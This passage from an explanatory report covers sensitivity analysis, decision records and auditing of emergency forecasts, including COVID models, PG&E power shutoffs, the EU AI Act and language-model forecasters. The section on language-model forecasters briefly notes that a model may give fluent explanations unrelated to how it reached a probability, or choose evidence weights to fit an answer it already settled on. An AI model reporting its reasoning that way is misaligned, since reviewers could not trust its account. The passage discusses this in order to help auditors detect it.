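Testing every combination of input values soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Three values for each of 19 inputs make more than a billion combinations. Analysts of large models therefore often work in two stages. They first screen all the inputs using relatively few model runs, then study more closely the ones that seem to matter.

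Morris screening, named after the statistician Max Morris, works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting value for every input and run the model.
2. Change one input by a fixed step and run the model again. The change in the output divided by the size of the step is that input's elementary effect.
3. Leave that input at its new value and change the next one, until every input has moved once.
4. Repeat from perhaps ten other random starting points.
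5. For each input, calculate the average size of its effects, ignoring plus and minus signs, and how much the effects vary.

An input with a large average effect is important. If the effect varies widely, it depends on the values of the other inputs or changes across the input's own range. In the town, raising the likelihood ratio from 3 to 5 adds 1.9 percentage points to the forecast if the prior is 1% and 4.9 points if it is 3%. Morris screening would detect that variation but not its source. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* notes that the method gives only a rough index of interactions and does not identify which inputs interact.

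Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the output, a measure of how widely it spreads. The first-order index of an input is

S = variance of the average output at each value of the input ÷ total variance of the output

The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y), where Y is the output. For the town's action, we can score an evacuation as 1 and staying as 0, and treat the 27 settings as equally likely. The average score is 1/9 when the prior is 1%, 7/9 when it is 2% and 1 when it is 3%. Those three averages have a variance of 0.143 and all 27 scores have a variance of 0.233, so the prior's first-order index is 0.143 ÷ 0.233, or 0.61.

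A second measure, the total index, also includes every interaction involving the input. *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* (2020) describes the usual practice of calculating both measures and treating the difference between them as the size of the interactions.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.05 | 0.21 |
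| Threshold | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The likelihood ratio's influence appears negligible on its own, but it is four times as large when interactions are included. The first-order indices add up to 0.74, so interactions account for about a quarter of the variance. If the analyst had studied the probability of a flood instead of the action, both of the threshold's indices would have been zero, because the threshold is not used to calculate the probability. A report based on those indices would have left out one of the two inputs that can individually reverse the town's decision.

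The indices, like the counts, depend on the analyst's choices, and widening an input's range will usually raise its index. The formulas also assume that the inputs vary independently, which may not be true in a real town. Waterlogged ground, for example, could raise the prior and also make the gauge give more false alarms.

Computing time also limits their use. With 19 inputs, ten Morris paths take 200 runs (20 per path), while a standard Sobol design with 1,000 sample points takes 21,000. If each run of a flood model took a minute, the Morris runs would take a little over three hours and the Sobol runs about two weeks.

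### CovidSim and Cornell

The best-known sensitivity study of an emergency model, published in 2021 by Dutch, British and Polish researchers, examined CovidSim, the Imperial College London simulation that helped persuade the British government to try to suppress Covid-19 in March 2020. CovidSim follows simulated individuals through homes, schools and workplaces. The researchers tried to find out how much the 940 parameters in its input files affected its results.

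With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose 60 parameters to explore, then narrowed them to 19. They gave each a range of equally likely values and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios. Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. These were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. Interactions between parameters explained at most 10% to 20% of the variance.

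Relative to their averages, predicted deaths varied three times as much as the parameters in the first scenario and twice as much in the second. For the first scenario, Imperial's original report predicted 8,700 deaths and the current version of the model predicted 9,500. The average across the new runs was almost double that 9,500, and some improbable runs gave five or six times as many deaths. In the second scenario, the standard run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other reasonable inputs the same model reached that number in under 200 days.

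Even these wide ranges did not include the number of deaths Britain recorded. The model's epidemic started too slowly, and its results depended heavily on parts of the scenario that the researchers held fixed, such as how many people each case infected at first. A range obtained by varying parameters inside one model can therefore be wide and still miss the actual outcome, as the Nankai Trough committee's two models also suggest. Imperial's main message was that Britain needed several measures at once. The study measured deaths rather than policy decisions, so its results don't show how many of the 3,000 runs would have supported a different policy.

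In the summer of 2020, Cornell University had to choose between bringing students back to its campus in Ithaca, New York, with compulsory testing, and teaching online. Its modellers tested how sensitive this decision was to their assumptions. In *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, Frazier, Cashore and colleagues (2022) first varied their parameters together in 2,000 combinations, using a Latin hypercube, a sampling plan that spreads a limited number of runs evenly across every input's range. The forecast was very imprecise. Moving a single parameter across its plausible range could change infections by more than 500, against a baseline of about 250.

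They then drew 200 combinations of parameter values from their priors and simulated both options under each. The number of infections was very uncertain, but reopening led to fewer than teaching online in almost every case, and where it did not, the difference was small. Many students planned to return to Ithaca anyway, and the university could not easily make them take tests if it taught online, so a fast-spreading virus would have spread under both options.

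That conclusion still depended on assumptions that every combination shared, especially about how students would behave off campus. Frazier and colleagues were also assessing their own advice. They later calculated that an online term would have matched the actual result only if more than 80% of the returning students had kept taking tests, which seems a lot to expect of volunteers.

### What to prepare and what to leave for the day

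A duty officer with 20 minutes cannot run 2,000 simulations, but most of the work can be finished before the flood season, including agreeing on the ranges, screening the inputs, running the slow models and storing the recommended action for each combination. Engineers prepare the ACAS X table of instructions in this way. For a flood model that is too slow even for this, the European Commission suggests an emulator, which is a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs of the full model.

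The town could give its officers a table that is based on the likelihood ratio of the gauge's reading and covers every prior from 1% to 3%.

| Action | Threshold anywhere from 4% to 8% | Threshold fixed at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Ratio below 1.3 | Ratio below 1.7 |
| Ask the emergency manager | 1.3 to 8.6 | 1.7 to 5.2 |
| Evacuate | Ratio above 8.6 | Ratio above 5.2 |

In the top and bottom rows, every prior and threshold leads to the same action, so the officer can proceed at once. In the middle row, the action depends on which prior and threshold are used, so a person should take over. Fixing the threshold in advance narrows the middle row considerably, which gives councils a practical reason to settle their values before the river rises. Today's reading has a ratio of 4, which falls in the middle row whether or not the threshold is fixed.

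Sending a case to a person helps only if that person can add something. The emergency manager should receive the break-even prior of 1.3% with the alert and ask whether anyone knows something the model leaves out, such as water seeping through the levee. The rule also needs a deadline and a default action in case the manager doesn't respond. The default might reasonably be to evacuate, since a mistaken stay could cause more than three times the loss of a mistaken evacuation. Before adopting the rule, the town should test it on data from past seasons to see how many cases would reach the manager. If nearly all of them would, the tool is advisory in practice, even if the town bought it to direct action.

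Sometimes there is no time to agree on ranges. When Cornell urgently needed recommendations in June 2020, Frazier and colleagues set three important parameters to cautious values. The cautious value depends on the decision, so an analyst who sets every input to its most harmful value may miss the worst case for the decision at hand. Frazier and colleagues' worst case for infections after reopening had a fast-spreading virus, but their worst case for reopening compared with online teaching had a slow-spreading one, because a fast-spreading virus would have made the online term dangerous too.

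### Questioning the model's frame

All the tests so far take the list of inputs and the available actions as given. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) proposes a wider check, called sensitivity auditing, for models that feed into policy. Under its seven rules, auditors should look for mathematics used as decoration, look for unstated assumptions, and check whether anyone has distorted the uncertainty. They should also find the sensitive assumptions before critics do, press for openness, ask whether the model answers the right question, and test all the assumptions together.

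In one of their examples, a Dutch ministry asked the national public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the statistical link between them were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110 cases a year. Researchers who later analysed the calculation found 35 assumptions, some unstated, and asked a workshop that included the institute's own experts to rank them. The assumptions likely to affect the result most were also among the hardest to justify. The first on the list was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The assumptions that worried the workshop most came with figures borrowed from other disciplines, so varying the institute's own calculations would not have exposed them.

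An auditor of the town's model might first ask why it includes only two options, full evacuation and staying. Suppose the town could also evacuate just the streets beside the river for $0.3 million and prevent $20 million of the $40 million loss. At the central forecast of 7.5%, this would cost $1.8 million on average, including the losses it does not prevent, compared with $2 million for a full evacuation and $3 million for staying. The partial evacuation is the best of the three, but none of the 27 settings could have shown this because they compared only the other two.

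The auditor would also ask whose interests could have shaped the analysis. The gauge's manufacturer may have supplied the likelihood ratio, and the council may have left out losses in the village downstream, whose residents do not vote in its elections. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, urge modellers to identify who would win and lose, and to make sure that the debate includes the losers' concerns. They also warn that a modeller may hide uncertainty to make a prediction look precise, while an opponent of regulation may exaggerate it to discredit a regulator's assessment.

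A language model that produces forecasts is harder to audit because it may have no list of inputs to vary. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes testing the model's internals instead. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a concept. They can then measure how much the output depends on that concept. The paper gives screening job applicants as an example of a use an auditor might specify. Emergency agencies could try the same approach to see, for example, whether a town's wealth influences a forecast that should depend only on its river.

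In its guidance, the European Commission treats sensitivity analysis as the normal method for uncertainties that analysts can quantify. It says that they can extend the analysis to an audit when the framing needs deeper assessment or when stakeholders disagree strongly about the nature of the problem. It warns against "quantification at all costs" where the data are too poor for a meaningful figure. The guidance is for the Commission's own policy work, so a flood agency would have to choose to adopt it. The agency would have little proof of benefit, because the published cases show what auditors can find in a model but do not measure whether anyone made better decisions afterwards. An audit also has no natural end, since every model has more assumptions than anyone can question. Agencies should audit emergency tools in the months before deployment.

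### A one-page report

The results should fit on a page that an official can read in a few minutes. For the town it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Evacuate the town or stay, for the next 24 hours |
| Recommendation | Evacuate: the chance of a damaging flood is 7.5%, and the council's threshold is 5% |
| Prior | 2%. Tested from 1% (whole flood record) to 3% (more weight on recent wet years) |
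| Likelihood ratio | 4. Tested from 3 to 5 (false alarms on 27% to 16% of days without a flood) |
| Threshold | 5%. Tested at 4% (loss of $50 million) and 8% (loss of $25 million) |
| Does the action change? | Yes. Evacuate in 17 of 27 settings: 1 of 9 with a 1% prior, 7 of 9 with 2%, 9 of 9 with 3%. These are not probabilities |
| At the council's threshold | Evacuate in 6 of 9 settings. Only the prior matters |
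| What would reverse the advice | A damaging flood on fewer than one in 77 days like this one |
| Average cost of a wrong choice | Up to $1.3 million for evacuating, up to $4.7 million for staying |
| Not tested | Evacuating only the riverside streets, waiting for the next bulletin, losses downstream |
| Who decides | The emergency manager, within 20 minutes. If there is no answer, evacuate |

The report should list untested options on a separate line. Otherwise, an official may assume that the analysts considered an option such as partial evacuation and rejected it.

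If a tool ranks districts instead of recommending one action, the report should state how often each district stays in the top group as the weights change, since a modest change in weights can reverse a ranking.

### Do ranges help or confuse?

Officials may object that all this gives them more to read and makes it harder to decide what to do. Some evidence supports them, as when local leaders in Japan complained of confusion after the government replaced its single probability for a Nankai earthquake with two ranges. Other evidence suggests that showing uncertainty helps. In experiments, people made more sensible decisions about salting roads when they saw a probability beside the advice.

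Cornell's leaders handled uncertainty well, at least by the modellers' account. Frazier and colleagues presented their scenarios in public reports and at faculty senate meetings, with charts of infections at different testing frequencies and levels of pessimism. The leaders did not ask for a single number. They decided that if the campus opened, the university would test students as often as it reliably could, so that the plan would work under the widest range of conditions.

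The difference may be that Cornell's charts showed the effect of something the leaders controlled, while the Japanese mayors received two sets of probabilities with no action tied to either. But Cornell's leaders also had weeks to deliberate and experts on their own staff. Neither case shows how an emergency manager would read a page of ranges with little time to decide.

Delay is the easier part of the objection to answer, because the officer on duty only has to look up a result. It is harder to prevent someone who has already decided from using the ranges to justify that decision. A mayor who dreads the cost of an evacuation could point to the ten settings in which the town should stay. Agreeing on the ranges and the default before the season makes this more difficult, though a determined mayor could still override them.

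An agency could use a drill to test how its own staff respond to the one-page report. Half the officers would receive only the probability and the recommendation, and the other half would also receive the report. The trainers would include cases in which a supplied fact, such as an old flood record, puts the prior below the break-even value. If the officers with the report took longer than the others and missed those cases just as often, the agency should shorten the report.

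## What must be recorded so that others can check the decision?

The one-page report helps an official decide on the night of a flood. A year later, a resident whose house flooded may ask whether the official decided well, and an auditor may ask whether the town should trust the tool. Both need a decision record, which stores the forecast, inputs, settings and model version for one decision, along with what the official did and the reason they gave.

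People check such records in three ways, and a record that is good enough for one can be useless for another. They may reconstruct what the tool showed the duty officer at 21:40. They may rerun the forecast with another prior, weight or threshold to see whether the advice would have changed, or score the tool over many cases to check its calibration.

### The fields of a decision record

For the riverside town, a full record might contain these entries:

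| Field | Example | Needed to |
|---|---|---|
| Event and period | Damaging flood in the town within 24 hours | Reconstruct, rerun, score |
| Data, with arrival times | Gauge reading taken at 21:30, received at 21:36 | Reconstruct, rerun |
| Model version and random seed | Version 3.2, seed 1187 | Rerun, score |
| Prior, likelihood ratio and any weights | 2% and 4, with no weights | Rerun |
| Threshold and the losses behind it | 5%, from $2 million and $40 million | Reconstruct, rerun |
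| Forecast | 7.5% | Reconstruct, rerun, score |
| Display | "Evacuate" in red, with the probability in small type below | Reconstruct |
| Human action, time and reason | Evacuation ordered at 21:52, no local report against it | Reconstruct |
| Outcome | No flood | Score |

Together these entries cover most of what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls decision–action lineage, an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects.

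A log of outputs alone would hold one line for that evening, "7.5%, evacuate". A reviewer could not use it to work out what the forecast would have been with a prior of 1%, because different inputs could have produced the same 7.5%. If the tool had started from a prior of 2%, changing it to 1% would cut the forecast to 3.9%, and the town should have stayed. If the tool had started from 1.2% and used a likelihood ratio of 6.7 for the gauge reading, the same change would lower the forecast only to 6.3%, and the town should still have left.

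The record must include arrival times because agencies correct their data. Suppose hydrologists find a month later that the gauge was reading 30 centimetres too high. Rerunning the forecast on the corrected level shows what good data would have led to. To judge whether the officer had reasonable advice, reviewers have to rerun it on the data received by 21:40, so the database has to keep the original reading as well as the correction.

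Thresholds and models also change over time. Southern California Edison, which cuts power to prevent wildfires, attributes its larger shutoffs partly to improved weather models and changed thresholds, along with extreme weather. Anyone comparing two years of its decisions needs to know which model and thresholds applied on each day. Thresholds can also vary by place. The company that supplies NorthWestern Energy's forecasts says in the trade magazine POWER that each of the utility's 626 high-risk weather zones has its own thresholds.

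To score the forecasts, reviewers need a record of every one, including those from days when nobody acted. If the town kept records only for evenings when the forecast passed 5%, nobody could find out how many floods followed forecasts of 3%.

### Cutting the power in fire weather

California has one of the more detailed reporting systems for decisions of this kind. Its utilities sometimes cut power before high winds, which can push branches into live lines and start fires. These public safety power shutoffs also do harm. A California State Assembly background paper on the January 2025 shutoffs lists dead traffic signals, lost phone and internet service, closed schools, and people who needed to charge medical equipment. Some outages outlasted the backup supplies that communities had bought after earlier ones.

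Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, cut off 5,186 customers in eight counties on 15 July 2026. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) explains how it decides for local lines:

1. The weather and vegetation must meet minimum conditions. They include sustained wind above 19 mph, relative humidity below 30%, dry dead wood and living plants, and more than a 20% probability that a fire would become catastrophic.
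2. At least one of three further criteria must then apply. Either a combined fire risk score exceeds 6, or simulated fires spread faster than about 600 metres an hour with flames over 10 feet high, or inspectors have flagged trees or equipment that still need work.
3. The affected area must cover more than 140 hexagons of 0.7 square kilometres each.

The score in the second step combines the chance that a line starts a fire with the chance that the fire becomes catastrophic. PG&E calculates the chance of a fire starting as

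P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage)

with two machine-learning models, the first of which it trained on about 650,000 past outages. Suppose the wind gives a line a 2% chance of failing, a failure has a 5% chance of starting a fire, and a fire there has a 30% chance of becoming catastrophic. The chance of a catastrophic fire from that line is then 0.03%.

After choosing the circuits, PG&E compares the harm from a fire with the harm from an outage. Its Risk-Benefit Tool estimates the deaths and burned buildings from simulated eight-hour fires. For the outage, it uses past blackouts to estimate deaths per million customer-minutes without power, then adds the interruption itself and a cost per customer. It gives more weight to customers at particular risk, such as those with medical equipment. The tool divides the fire figure by the outage figure, and a ratio above one supports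 a shutoff. The ratio is not binding, and the meteorologist in charge may recommend cutting power to a circuit that scores below one because a fire can keep doing damage after the eight simulated hours. An officer of the company makes the final decision.

### What PG&E had to file

The regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, requires a report after every shutoff. CPUC's *PSPS Post-Event Reports* lists the filings by event and refers utilities to a common template. A new version took effect on 1 May 2026, and PG&E writes that it is still seeking clarification of some of the questions. Among other things, the utility must provide:

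- all the factors it considered for each circuit, such as wind, temperature and humidity
- a comparison of the threshold, the forecast and the actual reading for each circuit
- an explanation of why the benefit outweighed the harm, with the harm to the public quantified
- the alternatives it considered
- the times, places and customers affected, including medical customers
- any wind damage that crews found before restoring power
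- a description of the warnings it gave

PG&E filed its report on 30 July, and one of its officers verified it. The forecast had changed late. On 13 July, PG&E's meteorologists noticed an unusual combination of dry air and onshore wind, too late to give public safety agencies the 48 to 72 hours' notice they should get. PG&E began notifying customers on 14 July and decided on the shutoff at 12:30 on 15 July. Crews later found no damage or hazards on the lines.

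Outsiders can check a lot of this. The customer counts add up. Of the 7,790 customers warned, 5,170 lost power, 2,618 received a cancellation and two had closed their accounts. Another 16 lost power without any warning. Outsiders can also compare PG&E's forecast with public ones. The company writes that federal sources validated its analysis, but it also discloses that two National Weather Service offices, Hanford and Monterey, had decided not to issue fire weather watches or warnings. The Monterey office covers the Bay Area and the Salinas Valley, where PG&E cut power.

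Rerunning the decision is much harder because it would require PG&E's trained models and the fire simulator of its contractor, Technosylva, which runs more than 100 million simulations a day for the company. A table of circuits with their scores allows a partial test, since a reviewer could count how many would have kept their power if the threshold had been 7. To test a threshold of 5, the reviewer would also need the scores of circuits that PG&E never considered cutting off.

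The meaning of the score is also unclear. A product of probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the 6 must be on some other scale, which PG&E's account of its criteria does not define. It is also unclear how strictly the officer must follow the criteria. In PG&E's flow chart, the company turns off the power if any one of the three is met, which would be prescriptive use. According to the text beside the chart, the company might turn off the power, but no single threshold requires it to.

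PG&E's list of inputs to its Risk-Benefit Tool does not include the chance that a line starts a fire, so the tool's ratio may overstate the benefit of a shutoff. Suppose a simulated fire would do $300 million of harm and the outage $1 million. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 300. But if the line has only a 0.1% chance of starting such a fire, the shutoff prevents $300,000 of harm on average, and the ratio is 0.3. PG&E refers readers to two other filings for the full method, so a reviewer would have to check those for a step that includes this chance.

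All 24 local circuits under consideration in July had a ratio above one, as did one of the two transmission lines. The other line had no customers. The tool also supported cutting power to every circuit in the previous shutoff, which PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2026) describes. The earlier criteria may let through only circuits where a shutoff is clearly worthwhile, or the tool may support almost any shutoff. Its ratios for ordinary windy days would help distinguish these explanations, but a report on a single shutoff does not contain them.

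That earlier shutoff, on 10 and 11 June, also shows why the number of damaged lines is a poor test of a decision. Gusts reached 69 mph, compared with 55 mph in July, and crews found five cases of damage, including a broken conductor. The damage is some evidence that the forecast of line failures was reasonable. PG&E simulated the fire that might have started at each place, but nobody knows whether any of them would have started. Finding no damage in July does not show that the July shutoff was a mistake, because a shutoff can be worthwhile even when damage is unlikely.

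The June report's summary lists 28 local circuits in scope, but its discussion of the ratio gives 31. The two figures may come from different stages of planning, and a dated list of circuits would show whether they do. Companies also correct earlier reports, as PG&E did in a section of a 2025 post-season report, so an outsider should keep the original filing and compare it with the amendments.

Records should also cover decisions not to act. Before the Eaton fire of 7 January 2025, Southern California Edison was monitoring the wind but judged that it had not reached the level for shutting off its transmission lines, usually 60 to 80 mph, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. The National Weather Service recorded gusts of 59 mph at a nearby site at about 6 p.m., and the first report of the fire came just after 6:11. Someone judging that decision would need the readings and forecasts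 Edison had that afternoon and its reason for using that threshold.

### Lodging forecasts before the event

Even a complete set of records leaves room for doubt if the forecaster controls it. A company could choose the scoring method after seeing the results, or quietly leave out a bad month. Seismologists have dealt with this problem through the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network that tests forecasts prospectively, meaning against earthquakes that have not yet happened. A test runs as follows:

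1. The organisers fix the region, the period, the range of magnitudes, the earthquake catalogue that will settle what happened, and the scoring rules.
2. Each team lodges a forecast, or the software that produces it. A typical forecast gives the number of earthquakes expected in every cell of a map, divided by magnitude.
3. The teams can no longer change anything.
4. When the period ends, a testing centre scores all the forecasts against the same catalogue.

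One test checks the total. If a forecast expected six earthquakes and 14 occurred, the chance of so many would be only about 0.4% if earthquakes were independent. Another test compares two forecasts in the cells where earthquakes occurred. When both expect the same total, the average gain per earthquake is

average of ln(rate in forecast A ÷ rate in forecast B)

Suppose two earthquakes occur. Forecast A's rate was four times forecast B's in the cell where the first occurred, but only half of B's in the cell where the second occurred. A's average gain over B is (ln 4 + ln 0.5) ÷ 2, or about 0.35, which means that A's rates in those cells were about 1.4 times B's, as a geometric mean. Two earthquakes are far too few to prefer A with any confidence.

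CSEP grew out of a test in California from 2006 to 2010, which divided the region into 7,682 cells. During the test, 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more occurred there. One had a magnitude of 7.2, and seismologists could link 16 of the others to it. The test of totals assumed that earthquakes were independent, which was plainly wrong, and the 31 earthquakes were much weaker evidence than 31 independent ones would have been. Lodging a forecast in advance prevents the forecaster from adjusting it later, but when the events are rare, there is still little evidence to test it against.

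The international commission on the L'Aquila earthquake recommended continuous prospective testing for every earthquake model in operational use. Power companies could do something similar. Each morning, PG&E could send its regulator the probability of an outage and of a fire for every circuit, including those well below the threshold for a shutoff. If a circuit kept its power, the regulator could compare the forecast with what happened. If PG&E cut the power, nobody could observe whether the circuit would have started a fire, and these would tend to be the most dangerous cases. The regulator would then have to rely on the damage that crews found, which is an imperfect substitute.

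### What the EU's AI Act requires

Europe's general rules on records come from the AI Act of 2024, which imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these systems by use, including AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances or sets priorities among them, or triages emergency patients. The cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen and the ambulance tool in Sweden would both appear to fall under Annex III if suppliers offered them for regular use.

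The provider of such a system must design it to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act sets minimum contents for these logs only for systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other biometric data, so it does not list the prior, the weights or the screen an ambulance dispatcher saw. Some of this should appear in the technical documentation, which must describe the system's main design choices and assumptions. The provider must keep that documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but need not publish it.

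The provider must also make human oversight possible. The people in charge have to be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. The organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, has further duties. It must:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
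- ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system and report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months

Public bodies must also register their use of most listed systems and assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

Six months of log retention is long enough to investigate one ambulance call but much too short to score forecasts of rare events. For example, a flood tool's logs from one winter could be deleted before the next.

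A flood tool may not have to keep such logs, because Annex III does not list forecasts of natural hazards. A system that predicts the depth of a tsunami, like GenTEW, would probably fall outside the list even if a city used its map to order an evacuation. PrioReMap, which ranks flooded districts, could fall inside if a fire service used the ranking to decide where to send boats. A shutoff tool like PG&E's might count in Europe as a safety component in the supply of electricity, a category the annex lists separately. Weather models that solve only physical equations are probably not AI under the Act's definition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude models that use machine learning only to speed up such calculations.

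These rules do not yet apply to the emergency tools. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III. An agency that buys a dispatch tool before then should put the logging requirements in the contract.

### When the forecaster is a language model

Aid agencies have started to try language models as forecasters. In *From Data to Decisions*, Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026) describe AISHA, a system that searches many sources, proposes competing explanations and assigns confidence levels. Human analysts check its work. The three have piloted it in disaster settings and report that it made analytical judgements easier to trace, but they give no figures.

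A language model that reads web pages to make forecasts is harder to check than a flood model. It may give a different probability when asked the same question again, the pages it read may change, and the company that runs it may update or withdraw it. The decision record therefore needs copies of the pages, the exact instructions and every answer. The model may also give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the probability.

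Two methods published in 2026 try to replace the explanation with arithmetic. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, present AuditForecast, which works in three stages. The language model first chooses a simple statistical model for the question, looks up the data it needs and calculates a base probability. It then searches for relevant facts that the statistical model leaves out, discards those already covered and merges those that share a cause. Finally it gives each remaining fact an odds multiplier, and a fixed formula combines them:

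final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

This is Bayes' rule with several pieces of evidence. Suppose the riverside town's starting probability is 2%, the gauge reading has a multiplier of 4, and a report of water seeping through the levee has a multiplier of 1.5. The final odds are 0.0204 × 4 × 1.5 = 0.122, a probability of 10.9%.

Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and on a separate forecasting benchmark. With the language model GPT-5.4, its Brier score (lower is better) on the market Polymarket was 0.1225, compared with 0.1342 for an ordinary search agent and 0.1494 for the market's own prices. On a second market, Kalshi, the scores were 0.0870, 0.1028 and 0.1060, in the same order. With two other language models, AuditForecast still beat the search agent but not Kalshi's prices. On Polymarket's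 sports questions, AuditForecast scored 0.2517 with GPT-5.4, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With the other two models, it did only slightly better than 0.25 (0.2465 and 0.2398).

The separate steps also made it possible to audit the multipliers for a set of questions about share prices. A second language model, acting as judge, rated 73% of them as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. Overstatement was much more common than understatement. These figures need careful interpretation because the judge compared each multiplier with the later outcome, and good evidence is often followed by the outcome it made less likely. The town's gauge reading multiplies the odds of a flood by four, yet no flood follows 196 of 212 such readings. A judge who looked only at outcomes would mark most of those updates as wrong.

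*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting method that starts after the search for evidence ends. The method gives a language model one piece of evidence at a time, without the others or any running total, and the model describes how strongly that piece supports each possible answer. Fixed rules turn these descriptions into likelihoods, and a formula combines them with a prior. To avoid counting the same news twice, the method keeps only one item from each group that shares a source. It then measures each item's contribution by removing it and recalculating the forecast.

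Chen and colleagues gave LEAP and an ordinary method the same evidence. LEAP was more accurate with all five language models they tried, but its Brier score was better with only three. In a more detailed test, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.184 for the ordinary method and 0.088 for LEAP. Removing the prior from LEAP raised its gap to 0.213, which was worse than the ordinary method. Removing the grouping of shared sources instead raised it to 0.158, an example of the same problem as with the Nevada seismometers. LEAP used about twice as much text processing as the ordinary method.

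### Does the trace show what produced the forecast?

In both methods, a formula produces the final probability, so a reviewer can check this last step by changing the prior or deleting an item and recalculating, even after the language model has gone out of service. In the town's example, removing the gauge reading lowers the forecast from 10.9% to 3.0%, below the 5% threshold, while removing the levee report lowers it only to 7.5%. The evacuation therefore depends on the gauge reading. The two contributions, 7.9 and 3.4 percentage points, add up to more than the total rise of 8.9 points from the prior, because each item has a larger effect when the other is present. Displaying them as shares of the forecast would therefore be misleading.

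The trace is weaker evidence of how the model chose the multipliers. A language model that has read all the evidence might settle on a plausible final answer and then choose multipliers that lead to it. LEAP makes this harder by showing the model one item at a time, but the model's existing assumptions about the question could still influence its choices. An auditor can test the multipliers by submitting the same item 20 times to see how much the multiplier varies, or by reversing a key fact to see whether it moves in the right direction.

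The record should also contain everything the system's searches returned, because relevant evidence can be left out before the forecast is calculated. News of a ceasefire involving Iran was a main cause of the rise in share prices on 22 April 2026. AuditForecast's searches often found this news, but only about half of its forecasts for that day's prices included it as a factor. A reviewer who saw only the final list of factors would not have noticed the omission.

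Neither method has a published test on floods, fires or emergency calls. A town with two damaging floods on record has little data for calculating a base probability, whereas share prices have long histories and well-known statistical models.

### Privacy, workload and defensive records

Emergency records contain very private information. A recorded call may include the caller's voice, address and medical history. Even counts can identify people. For example, California requires a count of medical customers on each circuit, and if a rural circuit has only one, neighbours may be able to guess who it is. An agency can publish totals for larger areas and let an independent auditor see the full records on its premises. It can also delete recordings early and keep only the probability, the action and the outcome for long-term scoring. But nobody could then rerun a tool that analyses call audio,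 so the agency has to decide how long to keep recordings by weighing the value of a rerun against the risk to callers.

Keeping these records need not add much work, because software can capture everything except the person's reason. For a dispatcher who handles 100 recommendations in a shift, explaining every decision would take 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. Asking for reasons only after overrides would save most of this time, but it would make disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing. Extra work of that kind changed people's answers in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures. Asking about a random quarter of all decisions, once the call is over, would take about eight minutes and treat agreeing and disagreeing the same way.

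People who expect blame will write to protect themselves, and this objection to record-keeping is the hardest to answer. A flood officer might follow a poor recommendation because they would not have to justify doing so, or write "followed protocol" instead of an honest doubt. Adding fields to the record would not help, and could make it longer and less truthful. The agency can lock the stated reason before anyone knows the outcome, so that nobody can rewrite it later to look better. It can also keep reviews meant for learning separate from disciplinary ones, as aviation investigators try to do, but it cannot promise that a court will never ask for the record.

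## How have courts judged decisions made with forecasts?

Courts have examined such records in two well-known cases, about a flood in Australia and an earthquake in Italy. Neither case concerned machine learning, and both rest on national law, so courts elsewhere might decide similar facts differently. But the judges had to settle questions that any agency with a forecast may face, such as whether staff can set it aside and who is responsible if they do.

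### A dam that should be both full and empty

In January 2011 the Brisbane River flooded large parts of Brisbane and Ipswich, in Queensland. Rodriguez & Sons, a small company whose sports shop had flooded, sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. It claimed the four engineers running Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, should have released water days earlier, when forecasts showed heavy rain coming. The defendants were the engineers' employers: Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dam; SunWater, a state-owned company that supplied the senior engineer; and the State of Queensland.

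The dam stores drinking water and controls floods. The New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) describes these purposes as opposed, because a full lake is best for supply and an empty one is best for flood control. The compromise is a "full supply level" of 67 metres, above which engineers keep about 1.16 million megalitres of space free for floodwater.

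A rough calculation shows why forecasts matter here. If 100 mm of rain fell on the 7,000 square kilometres that drain into the dam, and the ground was so saturated that all of it ran off, the dam would receive 700,000 megalitres, or 60% of its flood space. Releasing that water at 4,000 cubic metres a second, the flow at which homes downstream begin to flood, would take two days, or longer if the rivers that join below the dam were also high. An engineer who acts on a forecast can start releasing water before the rain arrives. But if the rain falls elsewhere, the release may have submerged bridges unnecessarily, or wasted drinking water in a region that had a severe drought from 2001 to 2008.

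### What the manual required

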